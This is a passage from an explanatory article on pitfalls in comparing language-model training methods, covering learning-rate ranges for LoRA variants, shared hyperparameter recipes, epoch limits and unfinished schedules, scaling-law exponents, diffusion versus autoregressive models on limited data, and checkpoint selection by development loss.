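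Lee and colleagues then tuned LoRA and nine variants themselves. They trained four language models (Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B) for mathematics, programming, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. They tried four learning rates in every factor of ten, each about 1.78 times the one before. For some model and task combinations, they also varied the rank and the batch size. They tested all nine variants only on Qwen3-0.6B for mathematics and Gemma-3-1B for commonsense reasoning. Most of the other comparisons included four variants, and the one on following instructions included only DoRA.

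The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-0.6B on two mathematics tests after fine-tuning with rank 128. Lee and colleagues ran each method three times at each of 13 learning rates, six of which appear here.

| Learning rate | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 21.48 | 33.62 | 38.13 |
| 0.00002 | 48.37 | 49.08 | 49.43 |
| 0.000063 | 49.27 | 49.17 | 48.44 |
| 0.0002 | 49.60 | 48.22 | 43.84 |
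| 0.00063 | 47.08 | 43.91 | 34.37 |
| 0.002 | 1.27 | 9.48 | 17.35 |

PiSSA beats LoRA by 1.1 points at a learning rate of 0.00002, but LoRA beats PiSSA by 5.8 points at 0.0002, so a researcher who tested only one of these rates would report a winner that depended on the rate chosen. At the lowest rate, PiSSA leads by 16.7 points, but both methods score far below their best. With each method at its best rate, LoRA scores 49.60 and PiSSA 49.43. This gap of 0.17 points is smaller than the standard deviation over the three runs, which is 0.18 for LoRA and 0.19 for PiSSA.

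The best scores of all ten methods lay within 0.84 points of each other. GraLoRA, which divides the weight matrix into blocks and gives each block its own small matrices, came first, 0.02 points ahead of LoRA-GA. OLoRA, another variant with different starting values, came last. Lee and colleagues chose each method's best learning rate by its test score, which probably inflates all ten results slightly, but they tried the same rates for every method.

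With larger models, the best scores of LoRA and four variants were also close. They lay within 0.52 points of each other for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, 0.43 for Llama-2-7B on mathematics, 1.75 for Llama-2-7B on programming and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics. The Llama results come from single runs, so the larger gaps are hard to interpret. In the programming comparison, plain LoRA came last, scoring 36.68 against 38.43 for Init[AB], a variant that initialises both matrices randomly. With a smaller batch size, LoRA came third of the five.

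The study does not rule out that some variant is better. Lee and colleagues gave every method the schedule and other settings from the PiSSA paper, although the DoRA, MiLoRA and Init[AB] papers had used a different schedule. They also mention LoRA-One but did not test it. The LoRA-One paper reports a lead of about 2 per cent over LoRA on a Llama model after a thorough search of learning rates.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, after more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants and 22 tasks, including image classification. Scores were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other hyperparameters, and with suitable settings LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. He and Ye had helped to invent two variants, GoRA and RaLoRA, so they had no obvious reason to favour the original LoRA.

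### How well curvature explains the best rates

PiSSA's best learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B is a tenth of LoRA's. To see whether curvature accounts for this, Lee and colleagues estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue for each layer at the start of training. PiSSA's was typically about ten times LoRA's, which matches the tenfold difference in their best rates. The eigenvalues of Init[AB] and MiLoRA were about twice LoRA's, and their best rates were lower by factors of 1.8 and 3.2. For OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times LoRA's, but the best rates were lower by a factor of only about 18. DoRA and other variants that start exactly like LoRA also start with the same curvature, so this measurement cannot explain how they differ.

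An approximation in He and colleagues' review suggests why the starting values matter. As long as A hardly changes, plain gradient descent changes the full weight matrix in proportion to the learning rate times the square of A's size. Doubling the values in A therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate, and a variant that starts with larger values in A takes larger steps at the same nominal rate. The scaling factor α/r also affects step size, and researchers set it differently. In the MiLoRA experiments, for example, it was 2 for LoRA but 1 for MiLoRA and PiSSA. Two methods that both train at a rate of 0.0002 may therefore take steps of different sizes.

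The match between curvature and best learning rate is looser than it appears from the figures. Init[AB] scored 49.29 at its best rate, 0.00011, and 49.27 at 0.00002. If either score had changed by slightly more than 0.02, its best rate could have been ten times lower than LoRA's instead of 1.8 times lower.

The parabola also predicts that the method with the higher curvature will diverge first. But when Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 0.0011, PiSSA, which had the higher curvature, still scored 27.83 on mathematics, while LoRA scored zero. Curvature changes during training, so measuring it at the start may not show where a method will fail later.

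Lee and colleagues' use of AdamW also complicates the interpretation of their measurements, because this optimiser divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by ten makes its curvature ten times as high but hardly changes AdamW's steps. The measurements are decent evidence that methods with a sharper starting point tend to need lower learning rates, but they can't replace a search over those rates.

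### When a narrow range looks like inability

A poorly chosen set of learning rates can even make a model appear incapable of a task. Transformers use attention to access all the earlier tokens directly, while recurrent models compress them into a hidden state of fixed size. Recurrent models therefore need less computation on long texts, but researchers disagree about whether newer ones, such as Mamba and Hyena, can recall details as reliably as Transformers.

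In one common test, the model receives a list of pairs, such as A 6, I 9, C 7 and P 1, and must then give the partners of several items, so the right answer for C is 7. The pairs change between examples, so that the model cannot memorise them during training. Earlier researchers had concluded that the new recurrent models could solve this task only if the size of their hidden state roughly matched the length of the sequence.

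Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, repeated the test with a finer grid of learning rates. Two-layer Transformers solved the task over a wide range. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly at a few, some of which lay between the points of the earlier grid. With the finer grid, Mamba solved the task even when the sequence was much longer than the hidden state. Okpekpe and Orvieto found a similarly narrow window for Mamba on a task that required copying a string of tokens.

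A grid can miss a narrow range of workable learning rates if its rates are too far apart. Suppose a model succeeds only at rates within a factor of two of each other. A grid with one rate in every factor of ten would include a rate in that range about 30 per cent of the time. A grid with four rates in every factor of ten, like the one in the LoRA study, would always include one.

An architecture can express a solution if some values of its weights solve the task. One successful run shows that such values exist, but even a hundred failed runs may only mean that training did not find them. The earlier results for Mamba were failures of training, so they gave little evidence about what Mamba could express.

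Okpekpe and Orvieto go further and argue that the two families differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. Their results support this only in part. Hyena still did worse than Transformers at small sizes after tuning. With only one layer, however, Transformers failed the recall test at every width, while a well-tuned Mamba solved it. Other researchers have shown, under simplifying assumptions, that the hidden state needed for copying grows in proportion to the length of the string, which no learning rate can change.

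The number and width of layers, like the learning rate, could make Mamba look less capable than it is. In the copying test, a Mamba with 150 million weights scored 16 per cent when it had 24 narrow layers and 100 per cent when it had 12 wider ones. A researcher who matched the number of weights by adding layers would have concluded that Mamba cannot copy.

Needing a precise learning rate is still a disadvantage, because such a model takes more compute to tune and is risky to train only once. The problem may be fixable, since DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, was about as stable as a Transformer. Both tests use artificial data, and Okpekpe and Orvieto did not check whether the range of workable learning rates is as narrow when the models train on ordinary text.

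### Choosing a range for each task

The best learning rate also depends on the task and the batch size. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B did best at a rate of 0.0002 on mathematics and 0.000063 on instruction following. On Gemma-3-1B, LoRA's best rate for mathematics rose from 0.0002 to 0.0011 when the batch size rose from 16 to 128 examples. A range copied from another task can therefore miss the best rate even if the model and the method are the same.

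Lee and colleagues set a separate learning-rate range for each combination of model and task, but used the same range for every method tested on that combination. The range was 0.00002 to 0.002 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics, and 0.000002 to 0.02 for Gemma-3-1B on commonsense reasoning.

A researcher can check whether a range is wide enough by looking at where the best score falls. If scores drop clearly on both sides of the best rate, the range probably includes the optimum. If the best rate is the lowest or highest tried, the model may have a better rate outside the range.

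The full results for Qwen3-0.6B show how the learning-rate range can decide a comparison. At the five rates up to and including 0.00002, LoRA scores 21.5, 24.5, 31.9, 43.1 and 48.4, and PiSSA scores 38.1, 44.5, 48.1, 48.8 and 49.4. If the search had stopped there, both methods would have done best at the highest rate tried, and PiSSA would have appeared to win. At the next rate, PiSSA drops to 49.1 and LoRA climbs to 48.8. Three rates later, LoRA reaches 49.6, which is higher than PiSSA's 49.4 at 0.00002.

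The remedy is to extend the range until the best rate falls between its endpoints for every method, including the baseline. Researchers who extend it only for their own method give that method a larger search budget as well as a better range. Performance can dip slightly by chance and then rise again at higher rates, so a small drop at the last rate tried does not show that the best rate has been found. In all of Lee and colleagues' result tables, the best rate falls between the endpoints, and most methods collapse at the highest rates.

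### The case for one shared recipe

Some researchers prefer not to tune each model separately. They think a worthwhile improvement should work when other people add it to their existing models without searching for new settings.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published modifications to a Transformer with 223 million weights, such as different kinds of normalisation or attention. With few exceptions, they trained every version with the same hyperparameters and roughly the same number of weights or amount of computation. They compared the versions' loss and their scores on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and English-to-German translation.

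Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from researchers who had used the same software. SwiGLU, a small change to the calculation inside each layer, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 and raised the BLEU score for translation from 26.62 to 27.02. Dynamic convolution, a replacement for attention, scored only 17.03 BLEU, possibly because the shared settings did not suit it.

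Narang and colleagues responded to this objection by arguing that truly useful improvements should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic". They added that if the settings were to blame for the poor results, at least a few modifications should have happened to work well with them.

Narang and colleagues also tried tuning one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the shared settings, its loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, including different learning-rate schedules, and only two did better than the original settings. The best reached 2.265, with fewer repetitions and a slightly larger model. They took this as a sign of how hard such models are to tune. But the search also closed about 60 per cent of the gap to the baseline, which suggests that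 tuning matters when comparing models.

Narang and colleagues made an exception to their shared recipe for two modifications, Rezero and Fixup, because both did so badly with the standard optimiser. They switched the two to another optimiser and fine-tuned them at a tenth of the usual learning rate, but both still did worse than the baseline.

The argument from luck is weak because the shared settings were not chosen at random. They came largely from T5, an existing model very similar to the baseline, so the baseline was probably close to its best learning rate. A modification that raised or lowered the best rate would have been at a disadvantage. This could also help explain why modifications from the same software did well, since their inventors may have developed them under similar settings.

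### The same test with larger models

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications. They trained a baseline with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions on 23 billion tokens each, all with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, and compared their average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. (Zhao and colleagues speak of 20 modifications, but their count includes the baseline.)

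To judge which differences were real, they measured a noise floor, the amount by which scores vary between runs that differ only in their seeds. Three baseline runs scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Seven modifications scored within two standard deviations of the baseline's mean, six scored below that range and six above it.

If no modification had any effect and each of the 19 comparisons had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 62 per cent. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. Two improvements remained statistically significant after the correction. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where each layer normalises its values,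 gained 0.7.

Even these two results are less certain than they look, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. HybridNorm's gain at this size comes from a single run. A t-test that allows for the small number of baseline runs gives a p-value of about 0.11, before correction for the 19 comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the modification has no effect. Zhao and colleagues ran Softpick with three seeds and calculated a p-value of 0.005 from a t-test. The Bonferroni correction would raise that p-value to about 0.10.

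They then trained some of the models at three billion weights with the same settings. HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds. Softpick and six other promising modifications finished training, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. This is encouraging, but all seven were compared with a single baseline run, so an unusually poor result from that run would have made them all look better. The ranking of the seven also changed considerably, with Softpick falling from first at the smaller size to sixth.

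Zhao and colleagues kept the recipe fixed because tuning each model separately would bring back the unequal treatment they wanted to remove. They concede that this puts a modification at a disadvantage if its inventors recommend other settings, and that a different recipe might stop some of the larger models from diverging. A model that needs a lower learning rate should diverge at the fixed one, according to the curvature argument. HybridNorm's failure therefore shows that it cannot replace the baseline's design at this size without a change of recipe, but does not show that it would lose at its own best rate.

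### What a shared recipe would have concluded about LoRA

The LoRA experiments show the effect of using a shared recipe, because each of the 13 learning rates is in effect a different one. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA beats LoRA at seven of the rates and LoRA beats PiSSA at six, so the winner of a comparison at a single rate would depend on which rate the researcher chose.

PiSSA is not "hyperparameter-agnostic" if the term means that a modification must help over a wide range of settings. This agrees with the tuned comparison, in which PiSSA was no better than LoRA. A study with one shared recipe can't test for this because it has results at only one setting.

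The best argument for a single recipe is the amount of compute a learning-rate search takes. Lee and colleagues could run their search because fine-tuning a fairly small model takes little compute, and they needed only four graphics cards at a time. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion weights, and each run took about 16 hours on a machine with eight processors. Trying 13 learning rates on all 20 models would have taken that machine about 173 days, even without repeating runs with other seeds. Someone with enough compute for only one training run also has a practical reason to ask what happens when they swap one component and change nothing else.

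As with unequal search budgets, a win without separate tuning is more informative than a loss if the recipe suits the baseline. Softpick's win over a baseline with standard settings meets that condition. This reasoning often does not apply to the LoRA papers, because many researchers took their settings from earlier studies without checking that they suited plain LoRA. The learning rate may then explain a win over LoRA more than the variant does.

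Some alternatives take less compute than a full search for every model. Narang and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot keep hyperparameters fixed at least measure how sensitive a modification is to them. Lee and colleagues found that the ratio of a variant's best learning rate to LoRA's was fairly stable across models and tasks. LoRA-GA, for example, needed a rate less than a tenth of LoRA's in both of the comparisons that included all nine variants. A researcher who knows LoRA's best rate on a new task can therefore start the search for LoRA-GA at about a tenth of it and try a few values on either side.

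## Epoch limits and unfinished training schedules

Even when every model has a good learning rate, a comparison can rank the models wrongly if training stops too early. A limit on the number of epochs favours models that improve quickly and then level off over those that start slowly but end up better.

Suppose two models have these development losses after E epochs:

$$A(E)=2.0+\frac{1.0}{E}\qquad\qquad B(E)=1.8+\frac{1.6}{E}$$

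After two epochs, model A leads with 2.50 against 2.60 for model B. The models tie at 2.33 after three epochs, and after ten B leads with 1.96 against 2.10. A researcher who can run only two epochs and one who can run ten will therefore name different winners, even though both measure correctly. Reporting either winner without the epoch limit would be a mistake.

It also matters whether the limit is set in epochs or in training time. If an epoch takes twice as long for B as for A, A completes 11 epochs in the time B takes to complete 5.5, and the two are level at that point. B therefore needs 5.5 epochs to catch up when the models are compared by training time, instead of three.

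These invented curves keep falling, but on a small data set, real development loss eventually rises as the model memorises the training text. Each model therefore has its own best number of epochs, and a shared limit can be too low for one model and too high for the other.

### Checkpoints from the middle of a schedule

To get results for several limits, a researcher might train each model once for ten epochs and read off the loss after two, three and five. This saves compute but can mislead, because most schedules lower the learning rate as the run goes on. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate after a fraction s of the run (ignoring warmup, the initial rise) is

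$$\eta(s)=\eta_{\min}+(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi s)}{2}$$

If the final learning rate is a tenth of the peak, the rate halfway through is 55 per cent of the peak. A run planned to end at that point would have reached 10 per cent.

The parabola from the discussion of learning rates shows why this matters. Each batch is only a sample of the training data, so the slope it gives is slightly wrong. If those errors are random with variance σ², the model never settles at the bottom. It keeps moving around it, and its loss stays above the minimum by an average of

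$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta c)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

when the learning rate η is small compared with 1/c. The excess is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so at 55 per cent of the peak it is about 5.5 times as large as at 10 per cent. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run includes this temporary excess, most of which a shorter run with a complete schedule would have removed.

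The excess loss also differs between models. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.12 before the decay, of which 0.02 is excess, and model B has a loss of 2.15, of which 0.10 is excess. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowers A's loss to about 2.10 and B's to 2.06, so B trails A until the decay and then overtakes it. Rankings of optimisers can reverse in the same way.

The safest approach is to do a separate run with a complete learning-rate schedule for each epoch limit. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an option that uses less compute, which is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and start a short decay from each checkpoint of interest.

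### Looped models at two budgets

Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, studied looped language models, which reuse their layers, like the Universal Transformer, to do more computation without adding weights. The training software works out how to change the weights by tracing the error backwards through the repetitions. Shen and Li compared tracing it through the last four repetitions with tracing it through the last eight, in models that used 16 on average. They trained separate models for each budget and found that which method did better could depend on the budget.

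Both versions had 144 million weights and were trained for 4,096 updates. The eight-repetition version had the lower test loss, 3.270 against 3.294, but the four-repetition version took only 82 per cent as long to train. When Shen and Li gave the four-repetition version 4,986 updates to match the training times, it had the lower loss, at 3.252.

They then repeated the time-matched comparison with four times the budget. The table shows the four-repetition version's loss minus the eight-repetition version's loss, so a negative number means four repetitions did better.

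| Weights | Seed | Small budget | Four times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 million | 1201 | −0.020 | +0.003 |
| 144 million | 1202 | −0.016 | +0.002 |
| 388 million | 1204 | −0.029 | −0.006 |
| 388 million | 1205 | −0.033 | −0.006 |

The four-repetition version's lead shrank every time, but the winner changed only with the smaller model. In an earlier set of runs with four seeds and one fixed learning rate, the winner changed for three of the seeds.

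The lead depends on two quantities. One is how much the eight-repetition version gains from better slopes when both versions have the same number of updates, and the other is how much the four-repetition version gains from its extra updates. In the three seeds for which Shen and Li measured both, the first gain fell by 0.003 to 0.006 at the larger budget, and the second fell by 0.020 to 0.025. Extra updates are usually worth less late in training. If the loss after D tokens is L + aD^(−β), then multiplying D by q lowers it by

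$$a\,(1-q^{-\beta})\,D^{-\beta}$$

which gets smaller as D grows.

The reversal has little practical importance here, because using the small-budget winner at the larger budget would raise perplexity by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. In the small-budget comparison, both versions of the 144-million-weight model did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher rate might have changed the size of the lead.

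### How an unfinished schedule affected a scaling law

Anyone planning a large language model has to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. Researchers settle this by comparing models of different sizes at the same compute and fitting a power law to the winners:

$$N^*(C)\propto C^a$$

where C is the compute and N* is the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.88 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5 in 2022. With ten times the compute, the first estimate calls for a model 7.6 times as large and 1.3 times as much text. The second calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had judged its models partway through a learning-rate schedule meant for much longer runs.

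Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the disagreement and then removed its causes one at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs, using models with 5 million to 901 million weights and two web-text datasets. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

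| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out when calculating compute. This omission hardly matters for a large model, but in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, the layer held 94 per cent of the weights they counted.

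The warmup could also be left unfinished. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, and at small budgets the best runs ended before or soon after that point. To get past it, small models had to train on more text than would otherwise have been best. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup's length in tokens equal to the model's number of weights.

Learning-rate decay mattered much less than Hoffmann's team had thought. Kaplan's schedule lowered the rate over 131 billion tokens, but none of the best runs in the reproduction used more than 10 billion, by which time the rate had fallen by less than 1.5 per cent. Giving every run a complete decay changed the exponent only from 0.603 to 0.574. The final step tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging settings separately for each model size, and it brought the exponent to 0.518 without any decay. Making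 the corrections in a different order might change how much each one appears to contribute, but this last result shows that decay is not necessary to get Hoffmann's exponent.

Decay lowered the loss substantially, and its benefit grew with compute. Leaving it out had made models look worse but had little effect on which size looked best. This is reassuring for comparisons between sizes of one design, but an unfinished schedule may not hurt two different designs equally. Giving every run a complete decay also roughly doubled the experiment's compute.

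### Diffusion models and autoregressive models on limited text

The largest recent dispute about training limits concerns autoregressive and masked diffusion language models. Autoregressive models, which include nearly all of those described so far, predict text from left to right, one token at a time. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in gaps. For each training text, the software hides roughly a random share of the tokens, chosen between 0 and 1, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write a new text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps, often several tokens at a time, which can make it faster than an autoregressive model.

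For a text of N tokens, the diffusion loss is the average over many random choices of

$$-\frac{1}{rN}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p(y_i\mid\text{visible tokens})$$

Dividing by r compensates for the varying number of hidden tokens. The resulting average is an upper bound on the loss given by the model's true probability for the text, whereas an autoregressive loss is exact. A slightly higher diffusion loss therefore does not prove that the diffusion model is worse.

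In 2024, Nie and colleagues trained models on each text only once and estimated that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, pointed out that such an experiment can't distinguish whether diffusion models need more compute or more text. They trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs, and adapted the schedules to the number of epochs.

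With 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model trained for 50 epochs and reached a development loss of 3.71, while the best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and reached 3.55. At the model size and compute recommended for a single epoch, the autoregressive model's loss was 7.07 and the diffusion model's was 10.65. This gap is weak evidence about either design, because the diffusion model had barely started to learn. One epoch was only about 190 steps, and the diffusion model's loss was close to the 10.82 it would get by guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary.

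Prabhudesai and colleagues also estimated where the lines cross. The compute at which diffusion catches up grew with the number of unique tokens to the power 2.174, so twice as much text requires about 4.5 times as much compute. Their explanation was that diffusion models get more out of repeated text. They used an existing formula that converts E epochs over U unique tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

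$$D'=U+UR\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

The constant R describes how slowly repeated text loses its value. They estimated it at about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. A hundred epochs are then worth about 31 epochs of fresh text to an autoregressive model and 91 to a diffusion model. The formula fits the autoregressive runs less well, partly because D' can only grow, while the measured loss began to rise after too many epochs.

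Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar crossover with larger models. They trained models with one billion weights on 96 billion tokens, of which 0.5 billion to 96 billion were unique, and compared them mainly on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive model during training if the data contained up to about 1.5 billion unique tokens, which meant a full run of at least 64 epochs. With more unique text, the autoregressive model was still ahead when training ended. The crossover came earlier with larger models and later with better text.

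In another experiment, Ni and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion weights on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model overtook the other early on one programming benchmark, MBPP, but on another, HumanEval, it did so only near the end of the learning-rate decay, which covered roughly the last 7 per cent of training. A comparison just before the decay would therefore have given a different winner on each benchmark. Ni and colleagues suspected that this difference came from the prompts rather than the schedule, because the MBPP prompts included worked examples and the HumanEval prompts did not.

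### Whose settings were they?

Each team used the same hyperparameters for its autoregressive and diffusion models, and noted that these came from work on autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues thought this might give autoregressive models a slight advantage. Ni and colleagues called the choice "inherently unfair" to diffusion and suggested that their results understated its lead.

That argument depends on the settings suiting autoregressive models in this experiment, but researchers had developed them mostly for training with plenty of fresh text, where memorisation is a minor problem. After 50 passes over the same text, memorisation is the main problem, and an autoregressive model may need much more weight decay than the usual 0.1. Random masking already gives a diffusion model some protection, because it hides a different set of tokens on almost every pass.

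In October 2025, Gao, Luo and colleagues tested this in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, responding to the first paper and an early blog version of the second. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged each model's accuracy across six benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83 |
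| Autoregressive, randomly masked input | 47.98 |
| Diffusion | 48.08 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Autoregressive, dropout 0.1 | 51.30 |

Masking the input gave the autoregressive model nearly all of diffusion's advantage, and either stronger weight decay or dropout put it ahead. The dropout result conflicts with that of Ni and colleagues, who tried rates from 10 to 90 per cent, but autoregressive models still lost. Where dropout is applied may partly explain the difference. Gao and colleagues got their best result by applying it in the layers that process each token separately, while dropout in the attention layers barely improved benchmark scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried only attention dropout, which also did not help. Gao's team also used about five unique tokens per weight, compared with one in Ni's dropout experiment, so memorisation was probably a smaller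 problem.

Training was also limited in Gao and colleagues' reply, where the diffusion model's loss was still falling after 120 epochs. They kept the learning rate constant, so none of their models benefited from decay, and they tried extra regularisation only for autoregressive models.

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026), a smaller comparison, has the same difficulty. It trained both models for 20,000 steps, or about six and a half epochs, on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The autoregressive model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end, so the shared limit suited neither model.

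### The 2026 retest

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of model with weak and strong weight decay, using 100 million unique tokens. The table shows the models' development losses.

| Model | 140 million weights | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
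| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues reproduced the finding that diffusion models outperformed autoregressive models. With 8 to 16 times as much, autoregressive models had the lower loss at all three sizes. The original finding was therefore sound, but it depended on a weight decay that suited autoregressive models poorly.

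The new ranking is less certain than it appears in the table because the tuning was again unequal, this time favouring the autoregressive model. At 257 million weights, Xu and colleagues searched 27 combinations of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for the autoregressive model. For the diffusion model, they used the weight decay selected in that search and left every other setting unchanged, including a learning rate one-fifth of the autoregressive model's.

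One of the diffusion results also comes from an unfinished schedule. With weak weight decay, the largest diffusion model reached its lowest loss at epoch 141 of a planned 500, when its learning rate was still above 80% of its peak. A run planned to end near that epoch would probably have reached a lower loss. This affects only the weak-decay comparison, which diffusion won anyway.

Then there is the upper bound. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, scored the same diffusion models with the bound and with an exact loss for the order in which the model actually fills in tokens. Measured by the bound, diffusion needed 17.8 times as much compute as an autoregressive model, close to the 2024 estimate. Measured exactly, it needed 12.8 times as much. Newer designs that write text in blocks from left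 to right, and use diffusion only within each block, reduced this to 7.8 times with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times with blocks of four. (A block of one token would make the model essentially autoregressive.)

The curves Wang and colleagues fitted imply that the bound was about 0.05 above the exact loss for ordinary diffusion models at their largest budget. If the same correction applied to Xu's strongly regularised models, diffusion would move slightly ahead at 664 million weights, come close to a tie at 257 million and remain behind at 140 million. Wang and colleagues did not train their models for hundreds of epochs on the same text, so this is only a rough guide, but it supports Xu and colleagues' description of the losses as comparable.

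Random masking still seems to help a little once weight decay is strong. Xu and colleagues added a second prediction task with masked input to their autoregressive models. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the average loss over five seeds from 3.347 to 3.317. Chen and colleagues, training on 75 million tokens, got a larger improvement by replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, which lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841. But their weight decay was only 0.033, which left more memorisation to prevent. Random replacement also moved the best epoch from 16 to 28, and another method, which sometimes trained the model to predict tokens further ahead, moved it to 60. Chen and colleagues extended any run whose loss had not started rising after 100 epochs, so the slower methods had time to reach their best loss.

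None of these studies tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs equally thoroughly for autoregressive and diffusion models, so it is still unclear which can reach the lower loss on limited text. The difference in training length is much clearer. At 257 million weights, Xu and colleagues' best autoregressive model needed 16 epochs, while the diffusion model followed a 500-epoch schedule, about thirty times as many passes over the same text.

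## Choosing a checkpoint by development loss

Many researchers keep the checkpoint with the lowest development loss, because measuring loss taklittle compute and requires no generated text. But that checkpoint does not always generate the best text. A comparison can therefore favour the worse of two models if selection by loss finds a good checkpoint for that model and a poor one for the other.

### How loss can rise while the output improves

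Suppose the development text has ten token positions. An early checkpoint gives the right token a probability of 0.4 at every position. At six of them no other token gets more, so the right token ranks first, while at the other four some wrong token gets 0.5. The loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. A later checkpoint gives the right token 0.95 at eight positions and 0.01 at the remaining two, so its loss is

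$$-\frac{8\ln 0.95+2\ln 0.01}{10}=0.962$$

Selecting by loss keeps the early checkpoint, although a program that always picks the most probable token would be right eight times with the later checkpoint and six times with the early one.

The two mistakes account for 0.921 of the later checkpoint's loss of 0.962. If the right token had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01 at those positions, the loss would fall to 0.823 and the later checkpoint would also have the lower loss, although it would still choose the same wrong tokens. If the checkpoint were less confident, giving the right token a probability of 0.8 at the eight positions and 0.1 at the two, the loss would be 0.639, and the first-ranked tokens could all stay the same. A model that passes over a small data set many times tends to become more confident everywhere, including where it is wrong, so its loss can rise even while it chooses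 the right token more often.

The model always gets the correct preceding tokens when its loss is computed, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The loss also counts only one wording as correct, even where another would have served just as well.

These differences affect a comparison when they are larger for one model than for the other. Here is an invented case with two checkpoints per model:

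| Checkpoint | Development loss | Quality of output |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, epoch 2 | 1.10 | 30 |
| Model A, epoch 10 | 1.15 | 31 |
| Model B, epoch 2 | 1.08 | 26 |
| Model B, epoch 10 | 1.30 | 34 |

Selecting by loss keeps epoch 2 for both models, and A wins by 30 to 26. Selecting by quality keeps epoch 10 for both, and B wins by 34 to 31. Selecting by loss treats the models identically, but it lowers A's score by one point and B's by eight compared with selecting by quality.

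### Instruct-SkillMix

A real training run shows how much choosing a checkpoint by development loss can hurt performance. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to write instructions and answers that combined randomly chosen skills. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly available model, on 4,000 of these examples for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each.

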